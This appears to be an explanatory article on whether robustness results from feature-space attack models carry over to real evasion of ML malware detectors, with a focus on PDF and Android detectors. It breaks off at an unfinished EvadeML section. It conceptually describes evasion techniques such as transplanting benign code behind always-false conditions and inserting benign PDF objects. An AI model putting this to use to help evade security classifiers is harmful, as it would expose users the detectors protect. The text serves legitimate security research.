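# Do robustness results from simplified attack models hold for deployed security classifiers?

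## Background: files, features and two ways to model an attacker

A security classifier is software that labels files, programs or network traffic as malicious or benign. Many use machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to a large collection of already labeled examples and the model then labels new ones. Mail providers run security classifiers on attachments, and antivirus products run them on whatever arrives on a computer.

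Attackers respond by altering malware until the classifier labels it benign. This is an evasion attack, and a classifier is robust to the extent that such attacks fail. Researchers usually measure robustness by simulating an attacker, and the common simulation edits the numbers that the classifier computes from a file instead of the file itself. Real attackers cannot set those numbers directly. They have to change the file, which must still do its damage afterwards. Good results against the simulated attacker may therefore be poor evidence of robustness against a real one. Researchers have examined this gap most directly in detectors of malicious PDF files.

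### From a file to a verdict

The model inside a classifier works on lists of numbers, called features, so an earlier stage has to turn each file into such a list. One feature might be the file's size, and another might be 1 if the file contains a script and 0 if it does not. The standard terms come from *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019). The problem space is the set of real objects that a detector must judge. The feature space is the set of numerical vectors that the model receives. The feature mapping φ is the function that turns an object z into its vector x = φ(z).

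The model computes a score, f(x), from that vector, and the classifier flags the file if the score reaches a threshold τ. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, combine feature extraction, scoring and thresholding into one condition: a program P counts as malicious when f(φ(P)) ≥ τ.

Lowering the threshold makes the classifier catch more malicious files but also flag more benign ones. The true positive rate is the share of malicious files that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, tested a detector on 38,207 malicious and 90,834 benign PDFs. It flagged 38,163 of the malicious files, a true positive rate of 99.885%, and 10 of the benign ones, a false positive rate of about 0.011%.

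The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as a single number, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

A detector with a high AUC can still be unusable, because most files are harmless and even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1%, a mail service that scanned ten million harmless attachments a day would block 100,000 of them. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) note in *EMBER2024*, a benchmark of more than 3.2 million files, that many detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%. Their general classifier had an AUC above 0.99, yet it missed about one in eighteen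 malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%. Their PDF classifier's AUC fell from 0.9912 on ordinary test files to 0.9066 on malicious PDFs that every antivirus product on the scanning site VirusTotal had at first missed.

Those metrics describe performance on unmodified files, while evasion robustness describes performance under a particular attack. The attack starts from a set of malicious files, called seeds, and evasion robustness is the share of seeds for which it fails to evade the classifier. If an attack gets 70 of 100 seeds past a classifier, the classifier's evasion robustness against that attack is 30%. The figure may be different for another attack, or for the same attack with more computing time.

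### How a PDF becomes a vector

PDF became the most studied case for practical reasons. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2018) describes it as the most dangerous document format for carrying malware from 2010 to 2014, before Office files replaced it. The format is also easy to modify and complex enough to hide malicious content in.

A PDF file has four parts. The header is a line of text with the format version. The body holds the objects that make up the document, such as pages, fonts, images and sometimes scripts. The cross-reference table lists where each object sits in the file, and the trailer identifies the root object, called the catalog. A PDF reader reads the trailer first, goes to the catalog and follows references from one object to the next, using the table to locate each one.

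These references form a graph, often with loops, because a page usually points back to the list of pages that contains it. Šrndić and Laskov reduce the graph to a tree by keeping the shortest route to each object. A structural path is the sequence of names along a route from the catalog to an end point. The path /Pages/Count, for instance, leads to the number of pages.

In *Hidost* (2016), a paper on the detector's successor, Šrndić and Laskov illustrate this with a toy file of four objects: a catalog, a list of pages and two pages. The catalog has an entry called OpenAction, which specifies what happens when someone opens the document. Inside it, the entry S marks the action as JavaScript and JS holds the script. A simple detector might have only six features, each recording whether one of these paths is present, in this order: /OpenAction/S, /OpenAction/JS, /Pages/Count, /Metadata, /PageLayout,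 /Names/JavaScript. The toy file has only the first three paths, so its vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

The real detector, which later papers call SL2013, does the same on a larger scale. Its developers found over nine million distinct paths in their collection and kept the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files. Paths to scripts that run when the file is opened were typical of malicious files, while metadata was typical of benign ones, probably because malware authors omit metadata to keep files small. Hidost merges paths with the same meaning, such as those that differ only in the name a document gives to a font, so it needs far fewer features.

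PDFrate, the other detector that recurs in this literature, uses 202 hand-picked features of content and metadata, including keyword counts, the length of the author field and file size. Both detectors are old designs, but *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025) still describes PDF malware research as building mainly on them.

### The attacker who edits numbers and the attacker who edits files

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an evasion attack as one that produces an adversarial example, which is an input altered, often only minimally, so that the classifier assigns it a class the attacker chose. The two ways to model an attacker differ in what the attacker alters.

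In a feature-space attack, the attacker starts from the vector x of a malicious file and adds a perturbation δ, a list of changes to the individual features, so that the classifier labels x + δ benign. Without some restriction this would be trivial, since the attacker could swap in the vector of any harmless file. The usual restriction is on the size of δ, measured by an l_p norm:

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

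With p = 1, this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2, it is the straight-line distance. l_0 is the number of features that change, and l_∞ is the largest single change. These two share the name, although the formula does not directly apply to them. If an attacker flips three features of a binary vector, the l_0 and l_1 sizes are both 3, the l_2 size is √3 (about 1.73), and the l_∞ size is 1.

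Some attacks set a hard limit on this size, while others add a penalty that grows with it. The simulated attacker in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) looks for the vector x that minimises f(x) + λ·c(x_M, x). Here x_M is the vector of the original malicious file, c is the squared l_2 distance between the two vectors, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. A lower λ makes the attacker stronger, because moving further from the original is penalised less.

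A realizable attack, also called a problem-space attack, modifies the malicious file itself. The attacker turns file e into a file e′ such that the classifier labels φ(e′) benign and e′ still carries out the malicious function of e. The definition does not limit the size of the change. Evaluators have to establish separately that e′ still works, for example by opening it in an isolated test machine.

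### Adversarial retraining

Attacks also serve to improve classifiers. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on evading and hardening malware detectors, counts training on adversarial examples among the few defences that have consistently held up in experiments. Tong and colleagues use a version called adversarial retraining, which has four steps:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Run the chosen attack on malicious files from the training data and collect the vectors that result.
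3. Add the new vectors to the training data, labelled malicious, and train the classifier again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack finds no new evasions or a set number of rounds has passed.

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) distinguish retraining from adversarial training in the narrower sense, which generates new examples continuously while the model learns. Retraining suits comparisons between attackers because it works with any kind of model and attack. A researcher can harden one copy of a detector with a feature-space attack and another with a realizable attack, keep everything else the same, and then test both against the realizable attack.

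### Why researchers use the simplified attacker

Speed is the most obvious reason to use a feature-space attack. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, a standard feature-space attack on a malware classifier took 0.002 seconds per example, while a realizable attack that modifies Windows programs took 45.3 seconds. At those rates, 100,000 examples would take a little over three minutes with the first attack and more than seven weeks with the second. The realizable attack also requires someone to design changes that keep a program working, and an isolated machine for running live malware.

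Feature vectors also let researchers use gradients. For many models, a researcher can calculate how the score responds to a small change in each feature and move the vector in the direction that lowers the score fastest. However, Pierazzi and colleagues explain that the feature mapping φ for software is typically neither differentiable nor invertible, so a researcher usually can't compute a gradient with respect to the file itself and has no general way to recover a file from a vector. This is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. Several files may share a vector (SL2013, for one, ignores the wording of a document), and some vectors correspond to no file.

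Modelling attacks as changes to features also makes proofs possible. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that inserting material under the /Pages part of a PDF could switch on at most 1,195 features in the data studied. Every feature vector that such an insertion could produce therefore lies inside a region with known bounds, and software can compute a guaranteed limit on the model's output over the whole region without trying each vector. Nobody has a comparably simple description of the set of all PDF files that still work as malware.

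### Where the simplified attacker departs from reality

Tong and colleagues identify two differences between a feature-space attacker and a real one. The first is that a real attacker cannot change features independently. Adding an object to a PDF, with no other change, makes the file larger. A feature-space attacker can record the new object and lower the file size in the same step, producing a vector that may not match any file a real attacker could build.

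The second is that the size of a change to the vector is a poor guide to its effect on the payload. An attacker can pad a program with many instructions that do nothing, which moves the vector a long way but leaves the malicious function intact. Removing a single JavaScript tag barely moves the vector but may disable the attack. In the toy PDF, adding metadata and a page layout setting changes the vector to (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0), an l_0 distance of 2, and the script still runs. Deleting the entry that marks the action as JavaScript instead gives (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), a distance of 1, and the script no longer works.

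Measuring attacks by size comes from image recognition, where it makes sense because a person looks at the picture and would notice a large change. Gimenez and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails for malware, since the victim never looks at the bytes of the file. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) agree in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that human perception is not the test for malware, because a file "either performs malicious behavior or it doesn't". They still count changed bytes, as a rough measure of how hard an attack is and as a way to compare defences. That seems a fair use of the number, but a limit on size still does not describe what attackers can do.

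### Two steps from the laboratory to a working system

Hardening a classifier against the simplified attacker can still make it more robust to real attacks, even if the attack model gets many details wrong. Tong and colleagues tested whether it does. They treat the feature-space attack as a proxy for a realizable target attack, and call it a good proxy if a classifier hardened against it also withstands the target attack. In their experiments on PDF detectors, the feature-space attack was a good proxy for some detectors but not others, depending on the features that the detector used.

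Some evaluations now report the two kinds of robustness separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android malware detectors with one track for attacks on feature vectors and another for attacks on real apps. A detector must keep its false positive rate at or below 1% to have its robustness scored in either track.

A realistic attack model has to account for the system around a classifier, as well as use real files instead of vectors. Nasr and colleagues describe Gmail's system, which starts with a fast scan for known signatures. A routing stage, partly based on machine learning, then identifies the file's type and passes the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. An attacker who causes the router to mistake a PDF for another type of file may avoid the PDF scanner, however robust it is. Another layer can also stop a file that evades one classifier. A robustness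 figure for a single classifier doesn't rule out either possibility, even if it was measured with working files.

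## When a feature-space result implies a result about real attacks

Leaving the rest of the system aside for now, a test on feature vectors bears on real files only if those vectors correspond to files that an attacker could make. How close the correspondence has to be depends on whether the test is meant to show robustness or vulnerability, because the two claims have opposite requirements for the simplified attacker.

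### Two sets of vectors

Take a malicious file z with feature vector x = φ(z). Let R be the set of feature vectors of all files that an attacker could make from z and that still carry out z's malicious function. Let B be the set of vectors that the simplified attacker may reach from x, such as all vectors within a fixed distance of x. Call a vector evasive if the classifier labels it benign. A real attack on z can succeed only if R contains an evasive vector, and a simplified attack can succeed only if B contains one.

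In *Phantomware*, a paper on training detectors for new malware campaigns, Rullo (2026) writes V(m) for the set of all functionality-preserving variants of a malware sample m. R is then the set of vectors that φ produces from V(m). The variants that also evade the detector form what Rullo calls the feasible evasion set. If this set is empty, no attack algorithm can succeed, however long it runs.

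Suppose a tester knows that B contains no evasive vector. If every working variant has its vector inside B (R ⊆ B), then R contains no evasive vector either, and no real attack starting from z can succeed. If even one working variant has a vector outside B, the result gives no information about that variant, no matter how many other vectors B contains or how damaging they look.

Suppose the tester finds an evasive vector in B. It reveals a real weakness only if it also lies in R. Otherwise, it belongs to no file, or only to files that no longer work. For every evasion in B to count as real, B would have to lie entirely inside R.

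A larger B therefore makes a robustness result more likely to hold for real attacks and a vulnerability result less likely to. Both kinds of result would carry over if B equaled R, but nobody can specify R exactly for real malware. In practice, B and R often overlap without either containing the other, and then neither kind of result carries over to real attacks without further evidence.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), a paper on Android malware detection, describes a feature-space attack as "only a theoretical upper-bound" because an arbitrary vector need not correspond to a working app. This is right when B contains R for every seed, because real attacks then can't succeed on more seeds than feature-space attacks could. If B leaves out part of R, the feature-space success rate may be higher or lower than the real one, so it is not a bound. The bound also assumes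 a complete search. If an attack searches only part of B and finds no evasions, there may still be some in the rest of B.

### A detector with six features

A small invented detector shows both kinds of error. It has six binary features and computes

score = 2a + 2b − (c + d + e + g) − 0.5,

where a positive score means malicious. The payload needs features a and b. In a PDF these might be the entry that runs a script on opening and the script itself. The other four record harmless objects, such as metadata, that anyone can add without affecting the payload. The malware has a = b = 1 and the rest 0, so it scores 3.5.

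A tester who allows one change to the vector gets the lowest score, 1.5, by removing a or b. Adding one harmless object lowers the score only to 2.5. No single change evades the detector, so the tester reports that the detector is robust. But an attacker who adds all four harmless objects lowers the score to 4 − 4 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the malware passes as benign with its payload intact.

If the tester allows two changes, removing both a and b gives a score of −0.5, which counts as an evasion. The resulting file has no payload, so the detector would be right to call it benign. Every other pair of changes leaves the score at 0.5 or above.

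In this case, R contains the 16 vectors in which a and b stay at 1 and the other four features take any values. The table compares R with B for different limits on the number of changes.

| Changes allowed | Vectors in B | Working variants in B | Lowest score in B | Evasive vectors in B | Evasive vectors that still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | 11 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
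| 3 | 42 | 15 | −1.5 | 17 | 0 |
| 4 | 57 | 16 | −2.5 | 32 | 1 |
| 6 | 64 | 16 | −4.5 | 39 | 1 |

With two or three changes allowed, the tester would correctly call the detector vulnerable, though the evidence would consist of harmless files. The real evasion requires at least four changes. Once four are allowed, B contains all of R, so finding no evasions would have justified a robustness claim. But a reported evasion would be weak evidence of a real problem, because 31 of the 32 evasive vectors have lost part of the payload.

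In the example, a small change breaks the malware and a large one leaves it working, which are the two mismatches that Tong and colleagues describe. Raising or lowering the limit can't fix both. The tester has to treat a and b differently from the other features, an idea that Tong and colleagues develop as "conserved features".

### Constraints on files and constraints on vectors

Pierazzi and colleagues relate the two kinds of attack formally through constraints. The problem-space constraints, Γ, apply to the modified file. The attacker must make the file with the edits available, and it must keep its function, look plausible and survive preprocessing. The feature-space constraints, Ω, apply to the change δ to the vector. Γ must determine Ω, written Γ ⊢ Ω, which means that any file that satisfies Γ must produce a change that satisfies Ω.

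Dyrmishi and colleagues give an example from detecting botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. One detector's features include the number of bytes sent, the number of connections and the number of bytes per connection. The first always equals the product of the other two. A record of 10 connections at 500 bytes each must show 5,000 bytes, so an attack that lowers the total to 4,000 without changing the other two numbers produces a vector that no traffic could generate. The equation belongs in Ω because it holds for all real traffic.

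Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that a vector can pass such checks and still be unrealistic, because real objects are subject to further restrictions. Some conditions in Γ may have no counterpart in the features. For example, Pierazzi and colleagues mention the requirement that a modified program be about as large as ordinary benign ones, which a feature-space attack can't enforce if no feature records size. Ω is therefore usually looser than Γ and allows more vectors. If X_Ω is the set of vectors that Ω allows, and R now stands for the vectors of variants that satisfy Γ, then R ⊆ X_Ω.

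Theorem 1 of Pierazzi and colleagues gives a necessary condition for a real attack. Let T be a sequence of edits, so that T(z) is the modified file. With f and τ again standing for the classifier's score and threshold, the theorem is:

If some T(z) satisfies Γ and f(φ(T(z))) < τ, then some δ satisfies Ω and f(x + δ) < τ.

To prove the theorem, suppose that a real evasion T(z) exists. Its edits change the feature vector by a total of δ′, so φ(T(z)) = x + δ′. The file satisfies Γ, and Γ implies Ω, so δ′ satisfies Ω. The classifier's score depends only on the vector, so a feature-space attacker who applied δ′ directly would get the same evasive score. A feature-space evasion therefore exists whenever a real one does. Equivalently, if no change allowed by Ω evades the classifier, no file allowed by Γ does either.

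The same inclusion limits how far a real attack can push the score. Pierazzi and colleagues observe that no evasion in the problem space can have higher confidence than the highest-confidence evasion under Ω. In the six-feature example, the lowest score over all 64 vectors is −4.5, while the lowest score of any working variant is −0.5.

### What a limit on size does to the theorem

The proof requires that Ω follow from Γ, and an arbitrary limit on the size of δ does not. In the example, Γ requires that a and b stay at 1 and allows the attacker to add any of the four objects. An Ω that follows from these rules fixes a and b and lets the other features rise from 0 to 1. It allows the change that adds all four objects, so a complete feature-space search finds the real evasion.

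If we add to Ω the condition that at most one feature may change, the search over Ω finds no evasion, even though a real one exists. The malware with four added objects still satisfies Γ, but its change vector violates the new condition, which nothing about the files implies. The theorem remains true but no longer applies, because Γ does not determine this Ω.

Some limits on the size of a change follow from the files themselves. For example, Chen and colleagues derived a bound of 1,195 features for insertions under the /Pages part of a PDF, which holds at least for that kind of edit and the structural paths in their data. A limit can also be so generous that it excludes nothing, like the limit of six changes in the example. But in most malware experiments, researchers choose the limit by custom or because it suits the algorithm, so a robustness result covers only the working variants that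 fall within it.

Pierazzi and colleagues ran into this problem with a defence for DREBIN, an Android malware detector that adds up weights for the features present in an app. The defence, Sec-SVM, spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker must change more features to get the same effect. By that count, it looks like an improvement. Their attack inserted pieces of code from benign apps into malicious ones. It had to add more features against Sec-SVM, but it evaded both DREBIN and Sec-SVM with every app that the code-transplanting software built. That software failed on roughly 10 to 27% of apps, depending on the setting, which the researchers attributed to bugs in a research prototype. Adding an extra feature takes this attacker very little effort, and the researchers concluded that counting feature changes overestimates the defence.

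### From a vector back to a file

To find out whether an evasive vector matters, a tester cannot rely on Theorem 1 and has to turn the vector into a file, which is the inverse feature-mapping problem. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023), a paper on models that compare pieces of compiled code, describes the usual situation, in which the optimization produces a feature vector and the attacker then has to approximate it with an object that can exist.

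An evasion found in feature space can fail to become a real attack for two reasons. There may be no file with those features, as with the impossible byte count in the botnet example, or a suitable file may exist but nobody knows which edits would produce it. Only the first makes the evasion harmless, because an attacker with better tools may overcome the second.

Edits also have consequences that the attacker did not ask for. Suppose the attacker wants the change δ* and inserts a piece of code that supplies it. The new code may need valid parameters, imported libraries and further declarations, and each of these can switch on other features. The modified file then has the vector

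φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η,

where η collects what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. They compare it to projection in numerical optimization: the feature-space attack ends at a point outside the feasible region, and η is the shift needed to bring it back inside. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* deals with code, but network traffic has the same problem. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the side effects come from changes to packets. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) lists them among the main obstacles to evading malware detectors, together with the lack of an inverse mapping and the need to preserve function.

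Side effects can help either the attacker or the defender. Suppose the attacker in the six-feature example could add object g only by also switching on a seventh feature. If the detector gives that feature a weight of +0.6, the file with all four objects scores 0.1 and the evasion fails. If the weight is −0.6, the file scores −1.1 and evades detection by a wider margin than it would without the side effect. For real software, Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to compute the exact effect in advance, partly because the same insertion can have different side effects in different programs. In their own attack, they estimated the effects by first inserting each piece of code into a nearly empty app.

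An attacker who starts from the best vector and looks for a similar file may also search in the wrong direction. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* notes that the best real object need not resemble the target vector. The six-feature detector is an extreme case. With two changes allowed, the feature-space attack arrives at the all-zeros vector. The working variant closest to that vector is the original malware, which the detector catches. The only variant that evades the detector has all six features set to 1, so it is as far from the all-zeros vector as possible.

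This is why some attacks change the file directly instead of aiming for a particular feature vector. They check the new score, keep the changes that help, and repeat. Others follow the gradient in feature space with an approximate inverse mapping, as the Android attack did, and then check the finished file.

### When a feature-space evasion is enough

Theorem 2 of Pierazzi and colleagues gives two conditions that together guarantee a real evasion exists. First, some change δ* satisfies Ω and evades the classifier. Second, for every δ that satisfies Ω, there is a sequence of edits T such that T(z) satisfies Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ. Since the second condition applies to δ*, some valid file has exactly the vector x + δ*, and the classifier labels it benign.

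The proof constructs this file step by step. It assumes the attacker knows, for each feature, a valid edit that changes that feature by any desired amount without side effects on the others. The attacker applies the matching edit for each feature where δ* is nonzero.

The second condition means that X_Ω ⊆ R. Since R ⊆ X_Ω already holds when Ω follows from Γ, the two sets are equal, and a feature-space test gives the right answer whether or not it finds an attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise write that all vectors allowed by Ω can occur in reality if Ω translates the domain's constraints exactly. Digital images nearly meet the second condition, because an attacker can set each pixel independently. The toy detector meets it if Ω fixes a and b and leaves the other four features free.

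The condition is very hard to meet for software, and it is stronger than a single real attack requires. An attacker needs only one evasive vector that corresponds to a working file. The theorem covers every δ to guarantee success before anyone knows which change will evade the classifier. A tester who already has a particular vector doesn't need the theorem and can build the file and see whether it works.

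Pierazzi and colleagues add a corollary for cases where the second condition holds for only some of the features. The attacker can restrict the search to those features, and any evasion found there has a matching file. In a PDF detector, these features might be structural paths that an attacker can add one at a time. Such a search can prove that a classifier is vulnerable but not that it is robust, because it ignores everything an attacker could do with the remaining features.

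### Hardening on the wrong set

The simplified attacker is used both to test classifiers and to retrain them. Training a classifier against a harsher attacker than any real one guarantees that it will withstand real attacks only if "harsher" means that B contains R. A B that is large, or full of damaging changes, may still leave out the variants that matter.

Suppose the developers of the six-feature detector retrain it against an attacker who may make any two changes. The attack finds the vector of all zeros, the developers label it malicious, and training continues until the attacker can no longer evade the model with two changes. Several models meet that standard. The next table compares the original model with three alternatives, where s stands for c + d + e + g.

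| Model | Score | Withstands any two changes | Detects the malware with all four objects added | Flags a harmless file with none of the six features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2a + 2b − s − 0.5 | No | No | No |
| Model 1 | a + b − 0.75s + 0.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | 2a + 2b − s + 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 3 | 2a + 2b − 0.8s − 0.5 | No | Yes | No |

Models 1 and 2 both pass the two-change test, so retraining could stop at either, but only Model 2 withstands the real attack. Both also flag a file with none of the six features, because passing the test requires it. Model 3 is the best of the four. It detects all 16 working variants and does not flag that file, but a developer who chose by the feature-space result would reject it because it fails the test.

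When R ⊄ B, only an experiment can show whether hardening against B helps, because the outcome depends on how the model generalizes beyond the vectors it was trained on.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) reports such an experiment on a detector that converts Windows programs into images. The feature-space attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), can change every pixel, but each by at most a small amount ε. The realizable attack, MalGuise, preserves the program's behavior while rerouting some of its function calls through an added section of code that also contains instructions with no effect. MalGuise changes few pixels, but it probably changes some by much more than ε, so the resulting images are likely to fall outside the set that PGD can produce.

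PGD always evaded the undefended detector, but hardening the detector against PGD cut the attack's success rate to as little as 3.2%. The same hardening did little against MalGuise. At false positive rates of 1% and 2%, nearly all the hardened versions did about as badly as the undefended detector or worse. Raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 did not reliably help, and it lowered the detection rate on unmodified malware by 10 to 16%, compared with at most 8% for the smaller value. Hardening with MalGuise did not protect against PGD either, which still succeeded on every file. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can be called robust only with respect to a particular threat.

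MalGuise succeeded against the undefended detector only 13% of the time on average, which left little room for improvement. Retraining on MalGuise variants of recent malware still reduced the success rate to about 5%, and lowered the detection rate by no more than 4%. But training on real variants can also make a detector miss much more malware. When the researchers also replaced the older malware in the training data with MalGuise variants, the success rate fell only a little further, to about 3%, while the detection rate dropped by 32 to 44%.

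Hardening on unrealistic vectors sometimes works. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that it fully protected a botnet detector, where the unrealistic attack moved vectors in nearly the same direction as the realistic one. Hardening failed in their malware experiment, where the directions differed and the unrealistic attack moved vectors a much shorter distance. This suggests that a proxy can be useful without containing R, if it pushes the model to correct the same mistakes. However, this is an after-the-fact explanation based on a handful of cases, and checking it for a new detector requires some realistic examples.

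### The price of a set that is too broad

Making B large enough to guarantee that it contains R can make a robust classifier less accurate. If B is the whole feature space, a classifier that is robust on all of it flags every file. The problem is milder for a smaller B, but robustness still conflicts with accuracy on each vector in B that also belongs to harmless files.

Detectors built to withstand every possible addition are an example. Gimenez and colleagues start from the edits an attacker can make and put no limit on their number. If no edit can lower any feature, every variant of a file lies in the region where each feature is at least as large as in the original, so that region contains R. If a monotone classifier, one whose score never falls when a feature rises, flags the original file, it is formally guaranteed to flag every variant in the region.

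Whether R stays within the region that the guarantee covers depends on the features as well as the edits. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a histogram of how often each byte value occurs in a program's readable text. An attacker who only adds text still lowers the share of every byte value that the new text lacks. Some entries in the feature vector therefore decrease, and R extends beyond the covered region.

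Monotone detectors can flag harmless files because harmless content can no longer lower a file's score. In the six-feature example, a monotone detector would have to drop the negative weights, which leaves 2a + 2b − 0.5. It catches the malware whatever the attacker adds. But a harmless document with feature a and three of the harmless objects, which the original detector scores at −1.5 and lets through, now scores 1.5 and is flagged. Model 3 also catches every working variant of the malware, but it scores this document at −0.9 and lets it through. The monotone detector does worse because it doesn't let added content clear any file it would otherwise flag, even a harmless one.

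Herzog and colleagues cite a loss of about 13% in detection rate for an earlier monotone malware detector, which its developers considered necessary for security. They argue that a different architecture can avoid most of that loss. Their model, MalSets, converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position, so added features can never cancel evidence that is already there. A monotone final stage then computes the score. None of the five families of attack in their tests evaded MalSets, and it performed about as well on unmodified apps as the best detectors without such protection. The loss in detection rate from a broad B therefore depends partly on the kind of model.

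Even this B covers only attackers who add to an app. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that removing or obfuscating code is feasible, but they leave both out of their threat model. Either can produce a working app whose vector lacks some of the original's features, and the monotone score offers no guarantee for such an app.

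## How evaluators check that an attack is real

A realizability check tests whether a file with a given feature vector exists and still works. If it does, the vector belongs to R, the set of vectors of working variants. The check can be a simple rule about feature values, or it can involve running the file in a virtual machine and recording what happens. The choice of check can change a robustness figure considerably.

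Pierazzi and colleagues divide problem-space constraints into four types: available transformations, preserved semantics, plausibility, and robustness to preprocessing. They ask attack designers to specify all four. Evaluators can also check the modified file against each one.

### Four conditions on a modified file

The available transformations are the edits an attacker can carry out automatically, such as inserting an object into a PDF. Evaluators rarely check separately that an attack uses only these edits, because attack software makes only the edits its developers built in. Mistakes come from the developers' choice of edits. Earlier studies often let the attacker insert content but not remove it, because they assumed removal would break the malware. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) argue in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* that this underestimates attackers, and EvadeML, their attack on PDF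 detectors, also deletes and replaces objects. The list of edits can also be too generous. Tong and colleagues count MalGAN, which uses a neural network to add features to a malicious file's feature vector, as a realizable attack although it produces no PDF files. They reason that an attacker could add the matching objects, at least against detectors that look at a document's structure.

An attack preserves semantics if the modified file still does what the original did. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs, so Pierazzi and colleagues define two files as equivalent with respect to a suite of tests, Υ, if every test in it gives the same result for both. Passing these tests doesn't prove equivalence in general, because the tests may not cover everything the original does. For example, a test that checks for one network request can't detect the loss of a function that would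 have started a week later.

Evaluators usually open the file in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that records the file's behavior. A sandbox can reject working malware because it has the wrong version of a PDF reader, because a server the malware contacts is missing, or because the malware detects the virtual machine and stays inactive. It can also accept damaged malware if the recorded behavior still occurs but another part of the payload no longer works.

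Plausibility concerns how the object looks to a person. Researchers have tested it by surveying developers about altered source code and running user studies on eyeglass frames designed to fool face recognition. For malware, they usually use checks that are easier to automate. The only plausibility check that Pierazzi and colleagues list for EvadeML is that a PDF reader can still parse and open the file. This check rules out corrupt documents, but an analyst might still find the contents odd.

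Robustness to preprocessing means that the attack survives whatever a defender does to files before classifying them, such as removing code that can never run. If Λ is the set of expected operations, the formal condition is

A(T(z)) = T(z) for every A in Λ,

so each operation must leave the modified file T(z) unchanged. This is stricter than an attacker needs, since a tool could rearrange a file without stopping it from working or evading the classifier. The condition is also incomplete in practice, because evaluators can test only the operations they think of. Pierazzi and colleagues criticize several published attacks on this point. One added unused permissions to Android apps, which a defender could find and remove. EvadeML exploited the presence of font objects, which the PDF detectors had wrongly learned to treat as a sign of a harmless file, and a filter could take that advantage away.

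### How much each check establishes

Common checks differ greatly in strength. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, and each row is for a file that has also passed the checks above it.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The vector satisfies the feature constraints | No known rule about the features excludes it | There may be no such file |
| The file parses | A file with a valid format exists | The payload may not run |
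| The file shows malicious behavior in a sandbox | The recorded behavior occurred under test conditions | Other functions may be lost, and a filter may undo the changes |
| The file survives filtering and human inspection | The listed filters and the reviewers did not stop it | Other filters or reviewers might |

Xu and colleagues found that detecting a malicious payload in a file does not reliably show that the payload still runs. They tried Wepawet, an analysis service that detected payloads in PDFs but did not confirm that they ran in a real PDF reader. Random edits often disable whatever launches the payload but leave the payload itself in the file, so Wepawet still flagged many variants that would not have worked as malware.

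### Preserving function by construction

Some attacks need no behavioral test because they use only edits that should not be able to break the file, an approach called realizability by construction. The code-transplanting Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues is a detailed example.

The attack software finds a feature that the detector associates with harmless apps and extracts the code responsible for it, along with the classes and parameters that code needs. It inserts this code behind a condition that is always false when the app runs but that automated analysis can't easily resolve. The detector's feature extractor therefore finds the code, but the phone never executes it. The attack removes nothing from the original malware, so its behavior should stay the same. The researchers also excluded components that could change what a user sees, such as an entry that offers the app as a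 PDF viewer.

They handled plausibility in a similar way, by inserting real code instead of isolated, meaningless calls. Each transplanted piece could add at most one permission, and never one that Android classes as dangerous. They then compared statistics of the modified apps with those of benign ones. The vast majority fell within a range that covers 99.7% of benign apps. This is a weak test of plausibility because the range excludes only extreme values, and the researchers call the comparison qualitative.

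They also installed and started the modified apps on an emulator, which they call a "smoke test". The test would reveal a badly damaged app, but it does not explore every path through the code, so the claim that the malicious function survives rests mainly on the design.

Construction also depends on software that works as intended. The 100% evasion rate excludes apps on which the transplantation software crashed, and counting them as failed attacks would lower it to roughly 73 to 90%. Excluding them is reasonable when testing whether the detector can stop the attack, because the detector did not cause the crashes, but it would overstate how many apps an attacker could convert with the prototype. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an earlier transplantation attack broke most of the apps it modified.

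An attack that keeps files working by construction is limited to a few kinds of edits. The Android attack only adds code, so it provides no evidence about attackers who remove or rewrite code. An attack that tests each file after editing it can try riskier edits and discard the ones that fail.

### EvadeML: random edits and a sandbox

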